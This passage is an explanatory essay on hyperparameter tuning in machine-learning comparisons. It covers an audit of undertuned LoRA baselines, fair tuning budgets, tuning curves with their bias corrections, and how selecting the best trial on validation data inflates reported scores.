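If a random search draws $n$ independent, uniform samples from the search space, the probability that at least one lands in the best 5% of that space is $1 - 0.95^n$. This is about 95% for 60 trials and 64% for 20. The probability doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters.

A hyperparameter combination in the top 5% of the search space may still not score well. For three of the four training algorithms that Kasimbeg and colleagues tested, at least 70% of the combinations failed badly. In such a space, the top 5% makes up at least a sixth of the combinations that work at all, so it may include many mediocre ones. If only the top 1% is good enough, 60 random trials have a 45% chance of finding a combination in it, and a 95% chance takes about 300 trials.

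Widening the ranges can also lower the chance of finding good settings. Suppose the good settings fill 5% of a space, and a team doubles the (logarithmic) width of the ranges for two hyperparameters. If the extra space contains nothing useful, the good settings now fill only 1.25%. The chance that at least one of 60 trials lands among them drops from 95% to 53%, and the team would need about 240 trials to get back to 95%. Two methods with the same number of trials can therefore still be treated unequally if one has a tight range around good values and the other has a wide range chosen without knowing where the good values are. One remedy is to run a coarse search for both methods, then a finer one around each method's best region.

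### LoRA and its many successors

Poorly chosen learning rates seem to have shaped a whole line of research on language models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to adapt a pretrained model to a task such as solving math problems. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, which takes a great deal of memory. The weights are arranged in matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

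$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to a layer and $h$ is its output. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank is $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. LoRA trains $r(m+n)$ weights instead of $mn$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the full 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

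LoRA sometimes does worse than full fine-tuning, and dozens of papers have proposed improved versions. Some report large gains. PiSSA reports about 10% better accuracy on a set of school math problems, and DoRA reports a 37.2% gain on common-sense questions.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 such papers had treated plain LoRA as a baseline. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values for the LoRA baseline itself, on language models that generate text. Only 18 papers met this standard, and the other 46 were counted as using a fixed learning rate. Two papers tuned the batch size (the number of examples per correction), and one covered learning rate, batch size and rank. A few of the 46 had tried two values or had tuned on other kinds of model, so not all 46 neglected tuning entirely. Many of the papers that did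 tune reported only the final best score, so readers can't check whether the best value was at the edge of the range.

Lee and colleagues then tuned LoRA and nine variants themselves:

- PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, Init[AB] and LoRA-GA change the starting values of $A$ and $B$. PiSSA builds them from the largest components of $W$, roughly the directions in which the matrix has most effect, and MiLoRA from the smallest. OLoRA uses a different factorization of $W$, Init[AB] makes both matrices random, and LoRA-GA uses the slopes of the error on a sample of the task's data.
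- DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the form of the correction. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately. GraLoRA cuts the matrix into blocks with a small correction for each, and RandLoRA combines fixed random matrices and trains only the factors that scale them.
- LoFT changes the optimizer so that its steps resemble those of full fine-tuning.

The experiments used four models: Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Each name ends with the model's size in billions of weights. The tasks were mathematics, writing code, common-sense questions and following instructions. All ten methods were tested on mathematics with Qwen and on common-sense questions with Gemma. To save computing, most other experiments compared only LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA, and the instruction task compared only LoRA and DoRA.

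Lee and colleagues searched learning rates on a logarithmic grid with four values per tenfold step, over ranges that depended on the model and task. For Gemma on mathematics, the grid had 12 learning rates from about 0.00001 to 0.006. They tried three batch sizes (16, 64 and 128) at rank 128, and seven ranks from 4 to 256 at batch size 64. They ran each combination three times for Qwen and Gemma but reported no repeat runs for the larger Llama models.

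### One learning rate can support either claim

The Gemma results show how much the choice of a single learning rate can affect a comparison. The scores below are the percentages of mathematics problems solved with LoRA and PiSSA at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.00011 | 15.65 | 19.52 | +3.87 |
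| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| 0.002 | 13.33 | 9.57 | −3.76 |

When both methods use the same learning rate, the winner depends on which rate is chosen. PiSSA beats LoRA by 3.14 points at 0.0002, but LoRA wins by 1.35 at 0.00063 and by 4.30 at 0.0011. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA scores 20.68 and LoRA 20.46. That 0.22-point difference is small compared with the run-to-run variation, since each average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. LoRA's 1.35-point lead could also be chance with so few runs, but its 4.30-point lead is far too large for that.

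These numbers fit the earlier formula for splitting a reported gain if we treat each method's peak as its tuned score and ignore luck. At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA has no shortfall and LoRA is 2.92 points below its peak, so the reported gain is $0.22 + 2.92 = 3.14$. At 0.00063, LoRA has no shortfall and PiSSA is 1.57 points below its peak, so the reported gain is $0.22 - 1.57 = -1.35$. Nearly all of either result comes from the shared learning rate.

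The same table shows the effect of ending a range too early. A grid that stopped at 0.0002 would have included PiSSA's best value, but LoRA's best score would have been 17.54. Plotting the scores would have exposed the problem, because LoRA's was still rising at the edge. PiSSA's best score would also have been at the edge, so even someone who looked only at PiSSA would have had reason to widen the range and might have found LoRA's peak by accident.

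Using the same batch size for every method can be just as misleading. At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA beats LoRA by 3.14 points with batch size 64, but LoRA beats PiSSA by 0.91 points (20.00 to 19.09) with batch size 16. LoRA's best learning rate rose with batch size, from 0.0002 at 16 to 0.00063 at 64 and 0.0011 at 128. Lee and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study by Sangyoon Lee and Jaeho Lee, in which the choice of batch size could account for the reported advantages of PiSSA and MiLoRA.

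Still, the learning rate is more important to tune than the batch size. PiSSA's best score was close to 20.6 at all three batch sizes when the learning rate suited the batch. With the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, the best score at any batch size was 16.1. However, the peak scores of both LoRA and PiSSA fell once the batch size reached 256.

### How similar the tuned methods are

Across the other models and tasks, the gaps between peaks were also small:

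| Model and task | Methods compared | Gap between highest and lowest peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

The Gemma gap compares each method's best result across the three batch sizes. At batch size 64 alone, the five methods are 0.95 points apart. Gaps on Gemma were somewhat larger at different ranks, up to 1.67 points on mathematics and 2.15 on code. PiSSA tended to score lower than LoRA at low ranks and slightly higher at high ones, while MiLoRA did the reverse. Testing only one rank could therefore make either method appear to have a general advantage over LoRA.

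LoRA is sometimes behind, even though the results are similar overall. On Llama-2-7B code, it had the lowest peak of the five methods, 1.75 points below Init[AB]. That comparison used batch size 128 for every method, but LoRA did better at batch size 16. When each method uses the better of the two batch sizes, Init[AB]'s lead shrinks to 0.88 points. With only one run per setting, it is hard to say whether the remaining lead is real. On Llama-2-13B, no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point gap came from a variant that did worse than LoRA.

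*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result across a much larger range of methods. It tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, which included text generation, text understanding and image classification. Sweeps of the main hyperparameters showed that LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to the others. With suitable settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. According to Lee and colleagues, that study kept the rank and training length fixed and used only one size of language model, so their own sweep over ranks and model sizes fills a gap.

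### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee and colleagues trace the different learning rates to the curvature of the training error. Suppose that along one direction the error is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the lowest point and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

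$$\theta - \eta\lambda\theta = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent gets closer to the minimum only if the learning rate $\eta$ is between 0 and $2/\lambda$. At $\eta = 1/\lambda$, a single step reaches the minimum. If the curvature is 10, a learning rate of 0.15 overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it at each step, while 0.25 increases the distance by half. A real model has many directions, and the most sharply curved one limits the learning rate. A method that starts training where the curvature is ten times higher should need a learning rate about a tenth as large.

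Lee and colleagues estimated each layer's largest curvature at the start of training from 500 training examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Init[AB] and MiLoRA had about twice LoRA's curvature, and their best learning rates were 1.8 and 3.2 times lower. OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower.

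Curvature predicts the direction of the change well but its size only roughly. This is expected, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a bowl-shaped error, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each correction. The explanation covers only the variants that change the starting values. DoRA starts with the same curvature as LoRA, so any difference would have to develop during training, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure.

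A rough prediction of the best learning rate is enough to place the search range. Estimating the curvature of one layer takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. A known variant may not need this estimate, because each variant's best learning rate stayed in a fairly stable relation to LoRA's. LoRA-GA's was more than ten times lower than LoRA's, both with Qwen on mathematics and with Gemma on common-sense questions. The range should also move when the rank or the amount of data changes. With Gemma on mathematics, LoRA needed a learning rate 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256, and 3.1 times higher with 5,000 training examples than with 395,000. A team that raises the rank without changing the learning rate may wrongly conclude that a higher rank doesn't help.

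### Weaknesses of the LoRA study

Lee and colleagues report accuracy on the test datasets and describe no separate validation set, so each peak appears to be the highest test score among the learning rates they tried. This makes all the peaks somewhat too high. It biases the comparison between methods less, because every method in an experiment had the same grid, but it still favors methods with noisier scores.

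Lee and colleagues limited the size of their search by fixing the learning rate schedule, dropout and the choice of layers that receive a correction, mostly following PiSSA's code. They used no dropout, whereas the DoRA and MiLoRA papers had used a dropout rate of 0.05 and a different schedule. PiSSA therefore ran with its inventors' settings, but some of the other methods didn't run with theirs. In the tuning playbook's terms, each fixed hyperparameter adds a caveat to the finding that the methods are about equal. The caveats probably matter little for PiSSA, which had no clear lead even with its own settings, but DoRA or MiLoRA might have done better with theirs.

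The study also doesn't show that every variant is only as good as LoRA. Lee and colleagues name LoRA-One, which they didn't test, as an exception. Like LoRA-GA, it sets its initial values from the gradient of the loss, but it chooses and scales them differently. The LoRA-One paper was one of only two in the audit that tuned the baseline's batch size. Its authors also swept the learning rate thoroughly, and still reported a gain of about 2% over LoRA on a Llama model. That gain is similar to the largest gaps that Lee and colleagues found between tuned methods, and far below the 37.2% once reported for DoRA.

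## Giving each method a fair tuning budget

Lee and colleagues could run LoRA and its variants on the same grid because the methods share nearly all their hyperparameters. In many comparisons, one method has more hyperparameters or needs far more computing time per training run. A team then has to decide what counts as an equal tuning budget, which could be the same number of trials, the same computing time, or the same number of trials per hyperparameter.

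### Three ways to make budgets equal

A single comparison can meet one of these three standards and fail another. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training a language model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. DPO (direct preference optimization) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, limits how far the trained model can drift, and a hyperparameter β sets how strict the limit is. SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no reference model. Its own β scales the difference between the answers, and a second hyperparameter, γ, sets the margin by which the better answer should win.

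With the learning rate fixed, Pan and colleagues first tried seven values of β for DPO and all 12 combinations of two β values and six γ values for SimPO. They then tried four other learning rates with each method's two best settings, adding eight trials per method.

| | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters tuned | 2 | 3 |
| Trials in the first stage | 7 | 12 |
| Trials in both stages | 15 | 20 |
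| Trials per hyperparameter | 7.5 | 6.7 |

SimPO had a third more trials than DPO, but DPO had more trials per hyperparameter. The ratio of their computing times would be different again, because DPO also has to run the reference model on every pair of answers.

Trials are easy to count and don't depend on anyone's hardware, but giving every method the same number puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured this effect by comparing two ways of tuning Adam. One tuned all four of its hyperparameters, and the other tuned only the learning rate and left the rest at their recommended values. On classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better results on average with up to 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all four did better on average on movie reviews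 and two image datasets, although an unlucky search could still do much worse. Both versions are the same algorithm, so the difference in a comparison at ten trials each would have come from the choice of which hyperparameters to tune.

A team could avoid the disadvantage by tuning fewer hyperparameters, but it would then be testing a different method. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), an optimizer benchmark, treats "Adam" as a name for several optimizers. The version with only a learning rate to tune is easy to use but possibly limited, while the version with all four hyperparameters is harder to tune but can behave like older methods.

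Equal computing time is a closer measure of the resources people use. But it favors the method with faster code, and a well-known baseline has often had years of engineering that a new method lacks. The meaning of a time limit can also vary. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared automated machine learning systems and gave three of them the same nominal limit. Two treated it as a hard stop, while the paper's own system used it only to control a loop. A loop that checks the time only between trials can run well past the limit. The paper recommends reporting the time each system took alongside the nominal budget.

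A budget with a fixed number of trials per hyperparameter grows linearly with the number of hyperparameters, but the search space grows exponentially. At ten trials per hyperparameter, a method with one hyperparameter gets 10 trials and a method with four gets 40, while a grid with five values for each hyperparameter would need 5 and 625 trials. Such a budget also gives every hyperparameter equal weight, but Bergstra and Bengio found that only one to four of their seven mattered much on any one dataset.

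None of these standards covers how well the tuner chooses its trials. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares a tuner driven by a language model with TPE, a standard adaptive method, on the same search space and from the same starting values. The language model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte of text (lower is better) on its tenth trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd and didn't improve in the remaining eight. Each tuner ran only one search, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, if a team tuned its new method with the stronger tuner and the baseline with the weaker one, giving each 30 trials would not treat them equally.

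Earlier human effort is even harder to count. Someone who has worked with a model for years knows which ranges are worth searching, and Card and colleagues point out that we often can't measure how much that experience has narrowed the search. They doubt there is any simple way to make a comparison fair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the looser standard that every algorithm should get "a comparable opportunity to perform well". This is a sensible aim, but two people can disagree about whether the same experiment meets it.

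### The tuning curve

A team can compare methods at many budgets instead of choosing one. A tuning curve does this by plotting each method's expected best validation score against the number of trials. Card and colleagues showed how to compute the curve from a random search the team has already run, so it requires no further training.

Suppose the search produced a list of validation scores. Let $F(v)$ be the share of trials that scored at most $v$. If we draw $n$ trials at random from the list, allowing repeats, the best of them scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ do. The chance of that is $F(v)^n$. The chance that the best score is exactly $v$ is therefore $F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n$, where $F(v^-)$ is the share of trials that scored strictly less than $v$. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding up gives

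$$\text{expected best of } n \text{ trials} = \sum_{v} v\,\bigl[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\bigr]$$

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already used the same reasoning to define the expected best of $n$ runs. Other researchers had estimated the curve by sampling trials from the list thousands of times and averaging the results. The formula gives the value these averages approach, without the sampling noise.

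In an invented example, five trials of method A score 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80, and five trials of method B score 74, 75, 75, 76 and 76. For A at $n = 2$, the calculation is:

| Score $v$ | $F(v)$ | $F(v)^2$ | Chance that $v$ is the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 72 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 74 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 76 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Multiplying the first column by the last and adding the products gives 76.32 for A. The same steps give 75.60 for B. With one trial each, the expected best is the average score, which is 74.40 for A and 75.20 for B. So B is the better choice with a budget of one trial, and A is better with a budget of two.

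Measuring the budget in time can reverse the ranking again. If a trial takes two hours for A and one hour for B, then B leads after two hours, with 75.60 from two trials against A's 74.40 from one. After four hours, A leads by 76.32 to 75.87. Card and colleagues convert trials to time the same way, multiplying the number of trials by the method's average training time.

The formula works only if the trials are independent, as they are in random search but not in adaptive search. Card and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the number of trials run.

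### Rankings that changed with the budget

Card and colleagues applied the curve to several models that were current in 2019. Language models have changed since, but the examples still show how much a ranking can depend on the tuning budget.

One experiment compared two methods for sorting film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, an old statistical method, added up evidence from the words and short phrases in each review. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detected useful patterns in short stretches of text. Each method had 50 trials with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, but the CNN overtook it with more. The best trials reached 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the CNN.

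That crossing point is measured in trials, but a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a CNN trial took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. All 50 logistic regression trials would fit into the time of two CNN trials. After 16 trials, the CNN's expected best was 39.5%, still below logistic regression's 39.8%. Measured in time, the CNN probably overtook logistic regression after its 16th trial rather than around its tenth.

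Another example concerns ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word according to the sentence around it. Peters and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it was better to freeze ELMo's weights and train only a classifier on top (feature extraction) than to adjust the weights for the task (fine-tuning). To check this, Card and colleagues compared both options with GloVe, an older set of word representations that ignore context. GloVe was best with less than two hours of computing. Frozen ELMo was best with between about six hours and a day, which agrees with the 2019 conclusion. With a budget such as ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was best. Part of the reason is the time each trial takes, since two hours were enough for about four trials with GloVe but only one with frozen ELMo.

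The remaining cases are estimates of how much tuning would reproduce a published score. The four SciTail models needed between 2 and 20 trials. For BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2017, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. The BiDAF paper did not report how the model was tuned, and experience may have led its developers to good settings sooner. But someone who reran BiDAF with ten random trials would probably get a weaker baseline than the published one.

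Tuning prompts for current language models has similar effects on rankings. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure the budget for a prompt search in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. On hard mathematics questions with the default prompt, Phi-3.5 scored 26.3% and Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.9%. After a search of 1.5 million tokens for each model, Qwen2.5-3B led by 29.0% to 27.8%, and after 6.5 million it led by 30.2% to 27.4%. Each score after a search is a weighted average over the prompts that the search kept. A prompt that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, so the best single prompt might rank the models differently.

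### How far to trust a curve from a few trials

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives values that are too low on average whenever $n$ is greater than 1 and the scores vary. This happens because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Two draws from A's five trials make 25 equally likely ordered pairs, and in five of these both draws are the same trial. If someone ran two trials, the second would be a new trial rather than a copy of the first.

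Tang and colleagues correct this by drawing without repeats. With $m$ observed trials sorted from worst to best as $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the corrected estimate is

$$\sum_{j=n}^{m} v_j\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $n$ different trials, and the numerator counts those in which $v_j$ is the best. For A at $n = 2$, the weights on the five scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives 76.80 instead of 76.32.

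| Trials | A, original | A, unbiased | B, original | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.40 | 74.40 | 75.20 | 75.20 |
| 2 | 76.32 | 76.80 | 75.60 | 75.70 |
| 3 | 77.38 | 78.20 | 75.78 | 75.90 |
| 5 | 78.51 | 80.00 | 75.92 | 76.00 |

A's scores are more spread out, so the bias is larger for A and can change a ranking. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network called a multilayer perceptron, using distributions they had fitted to real trials. The LSTM was truly better at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but the original formula, applied to samples of 25 trials, put the perceptron ahead on average.

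Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who proposed the original formula, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They agreed that the correction removes the bias but found that it makes the estimate vary more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the original formula had a lower mean squared error. They also ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler classifier, then drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. They picked the wrong model more often with the unbiased formula than with the original.

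The bottom row of the table shows why. When $n$ equals the number of observed trials, the unbiased estimate is the highest score, so a single lucky trial determines it. The choice of formula matters less when $n$ is much smaller than the number of trials. At $n = 2$, the two estimates for A differ by 0.48 with five trials, but would differ by about 0.05 with 50 trials of similar spread.

Having too few trials is a bigger problem than the bias. If A's best trial had scored 76 instead of 80, A would not have led at any budget under either formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) found that real results for an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron also depended on which trials were sampled. In one sample of 25 trials per model, the LSTM overtook the perceptron after 13 trials by the unbiased formula and after 20 by the original. In another sample of the same size, the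 LSTM never overtook the perceptron by either formula.

Lourie and colleagues address this by drawing a confidence band around each curve. The usual way to get one, resampling the observed trials, fails here. Tang and colleagues had found that the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. Lourie and colleagues instead compute limits for $F$ that hold at all scores together, and raise those limits to the power $n$. For example, if the true share of trials at or below some score lies between 0.80 and 0.95, the chance that the best of five stays at or below that score lies in the much wider range from $0.80^5 = 0.33$ to $0.95^5 = 0.77$.

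They also recommend plotting the median best score instead of the mean. Half of all searches would do better than the median and half worse, and a rare extreme score can't distort it. They tentatively suggest calling the evidence for a difference between two methods strong if their bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and weak if only one does. DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3 are pretrained models for understanding text. With 48 trials of each and 80% bands, the evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better was strong at every budget.

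Such bands require many trials. In that experiment, a useful upper limit for the first $k$ trials at 80% confidence took about $6.25k$ trials, so 48 trials covered budgets only up to about eight trials. The bands need this many because a search can miss rare good settings. If one random setting in 50 is excellent, 48 trials have a 38% chance of missing every excellent setting.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, get further with the same 48 trials by assuming more. Near the best settings, they model the error as a smooth bowl with random noise from the seed. If we ignore the noise, settings whose error is within $\delta$ of the minimum lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the bottom of the bowl. The chance that a random trial lands among them is proportional to

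$$(\sqrt{\delta})^{\gamma} = \delta^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ (unrelated to SimPO's γ) is the effective number of hyperparameters, which counts only the directions in which the error changes. Halving the remaining gap to the best possible error therefore takes about $2^{\gamma/2}$ times as many trials, which is twice as many for a method with two effective hyperparameters and eight times as many for one with six. A fixed number of trials per hyperparameter thus gives too few trials to the method with more effective hyperparameters.

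They tested this model with 1,024 trials each for a small language model, DeBERTaV3 and an image classifier. It closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of trials. In tests with 48 trials, the older bands were useless after a budget of eight trials, while the new ones extended past 48. A researcher still has to judge by eye where the simple pattern begins. The language model also had only 33 million weights, so extrapolating for a much larger model would be riskier.

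### When the budgets were unequal

Published comparisons often give two scores and two different budgets, but not the individual trials needed to draw a curve. For such cases, Card and colleagues' rule is to accept a win by the method with the smaller budget, because more trials can only raise its best validation score. They treat a win by the method with the larger budget as possibly due to tuning. Their example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with about 1,500 trials. Comparing it with a new model tuned with fewer trials supports a conclusion only if the new model wins.

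Pan and colleagues found both outcomes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. AlpacaEval 2 tests instruction following and uses another language model as the judge.

| Starting model | DPO (15 trials) | SimPO (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 |
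| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 |

Under the rule, SimPO's wins on the base models may be partly due to its five extra trials, while DPO's wins on the instruct models stand unless they were due to luck. But the selected settings suggest that the range of values tried limited the results more than the number of trials did. On both base models, DPO's best β was 0.005, the lowest of the seven values. A lower value might have narrowed SimPO's lead, but more trials within the same range would not have found it. On all four models, SimPO's best β was 2.5, the higher of only two values. A wider range might have improved SimPO's results on the instruct models, so DPO's wins there are less certain than the rule implies.

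The rule fails more clearly when one search space is much better than the other. Suppose good settings fill 20% of the new method's space, because its inventors have spent months learning where to look, but only 1% of the baseline's. The new method gets 20 random trials and the baseline gets 60. The chance of finding a good setting is $1 - 0.80^{20}$, or 99%, for the new method and $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45%, for the baseline. The baseline would need about 444 trials to match the new method's chance. Under the rule, a win for the new method would count because the new method had only a third as many trials, even though there is a 55% chance that the baseline never ran with a good setting.

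A fixed exchange rate between prepared and unprepared trials can't correct for this, because the benefit of preparation varies by task. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) tested a list of five settings for the optimizer NAdamW, chosen from results on other tasks. On one image task, the five settings did as well as a broad random search of 15 trials. On translation and ad-click prediction, they did about as well as five random trials.

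Tuning budgets often leave out the trials used to choose the search ranges. Teja S and colleagues treat the ranges and probabilities from which a search draws its values as part of the optimizer, and want an optimizer's inventors to publish them. Few had, so they estimated their own by running a wide random search on the benchmark's tasks and keeping the settings that came within 20% of the best result. They didn't count those trials in the budgets because anyone could reuse the resulting ranges. That is reasonable when the ranges are used on a new task, but most of their test tasks had also been used to estimate the ranges. A budget of 16 trials in their results therefore excludes the larger search that produced the ranges.

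A method can also depend on another method's hyperparameter search. Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses it as the reference model for a new DPO run from the original starting point. If the first model is the tuned one, its 15 or 20 trials count toward Pre-DPO's budget, along with the trials for the second run. Pan and colleagues checked whether longer training alone explained the gain. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO with twice the training scored 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3 with the same amount of training. This equalizes the training per run, but Pre-DPO still has the longer hyperparameter search.

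The rule is safer if it requires the winner to have had both the smaller budget and a search space no better prepared than the loser's. A flat tuning curve for the loser doesn't meet this requirement, because it shows only that more trials in the same space would add little. To help a new method's win hold up, a team can search around the baseline's published settings, give the baseline at least as many trials and hours as the new method, and count every trial run while developing the new method toward that method's budget.

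## Selecting settings on validation data

When a search ends, researchers keep the trial with the highest validation score. That score is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse, and the excess can be larger than the gain a paper reports. The excess distorts a comparison if it is larger for one method than for the other and the researchers publish scores from the same data they used to choose the trial.

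### How choosing the best trial inflates its score

Suppose a team runs ten trials of a text classifier, and the hyperparameters being varied happen to make no difference. Every trial has a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that it would be right on 80% of an unlimited supply of new examples. On a validation set of 500 examples, the standard error of one trial's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} = 0.0179$$

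or about 1.8 points. One trial is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so its score is right on average. To come first out of ten, though, a trial needs more luck than the other nine. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and $1.54 \times 1.79 = 2.75$. The team's best trial will score 82.75% on average, although it is no better than the rest.

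| Independent trials | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.75 |
| 50 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 |

The best trial's validation score overstates its true accuracy by an amount that grows slowly with the number of trials and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of validation examples. With 5,000 examples, the best of ten trials would score only 0.87 points too high on average. The chosen trial's luck doesn't carry over to new data, so its average score on a fresh test set is 80.0%.

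Trials scored on the same validation set are not really independent. Some examples are hard for every trial, and some have wrong labels. A validation set with many easy examples raises every score, but this doesn't help one trial beat another. Only the luck that trials don't share affects which one comes first. A team can measure this by counting the examples on which one trial is right and another is wrong. If that share is $d$ for every pair of equally good trials, the average excess for the best of ten on $n$ examples is about

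$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two independent trials with 80% accuracy disagree in this way on 32% of examples ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), which gives the 2.75-point excess above. If they disagree on only 8%, the excess halves to 1.38 points. Real differences in quality also reduce the excess, because a trial that is far better than the others will be selected regardless of luck.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this case with 500 questions of varying difficulty, giving every configuration the same true accuracy of about 59.6%. The best of ten configurations scored 3.1 points above its true accuracy, rather than the 3.4 expected with independent errors, because all ten answered the same questions. With 50 configurations, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the best score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the interval was too high.

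Noise in the validation scores can also lead a team to pick the wrong settings. If one of two trials has a true accuracy of 81% and the other 80%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will score higher on 500 examples about 34% of the time. With 5,000 examples, this happens about 10% of the time. More generally, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued in 2010 that a selection criterion that is right on average can still lead to overfitting if it varies a lot between samples. The resulting bias can be as large as the differences between the algorithms being compared.

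### Which mistakes favor the new method

This bias can produce a false result when researchers report the validation score, choose settings on the test data, or tune only one method. The table continues the idealized example, in which every trial of both methods has a true accuracy of 80%.

| New method | Baseline | Published score comes from | Average false lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | Best of 10 | Data used to choose | 0 |
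| Best of 50 | Best of 3 | Data used to choose | 2.5 |
| Best of 10, trials disagree on 32% of examples | Best of 10, trials disagree on 8% | Data used to choose | 1.4 |
| Best of 10 | One run | Data used to choose | 2.75 |
| Best of 10 | One run | Fresh test data | 0 |

Publishing the validation score distorts the comparison little if both methods had similar searches, because both scores are too high by about the same amount. Otherwise, it favors the method that had more trials, which is often the new one. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two identical systems with three configurations each won about equally often. When one system had ten configurations, it won 76% of the time, and with 50 it won 94%. The mistake is easy to fix if there is an unused test set.

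Choosing settings on the test data causes the same bias, but it is harder to fix because no unused data is left. Readers are also less likely to notice, since the paper reports the result as a test score. Giving every method the same number of trials, as Lee and colleagues did in their LoRA comparison, limits the bias. It still favors methods whose results vary more between trials, and new methods can be less stable than established ones.

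Searching settings for only the new method lets chance raise only that method's validation score. Fresh test data removes this advantage, as in the last row of the table, but the baseline may still be undertuned.

### Stopping training on the test data

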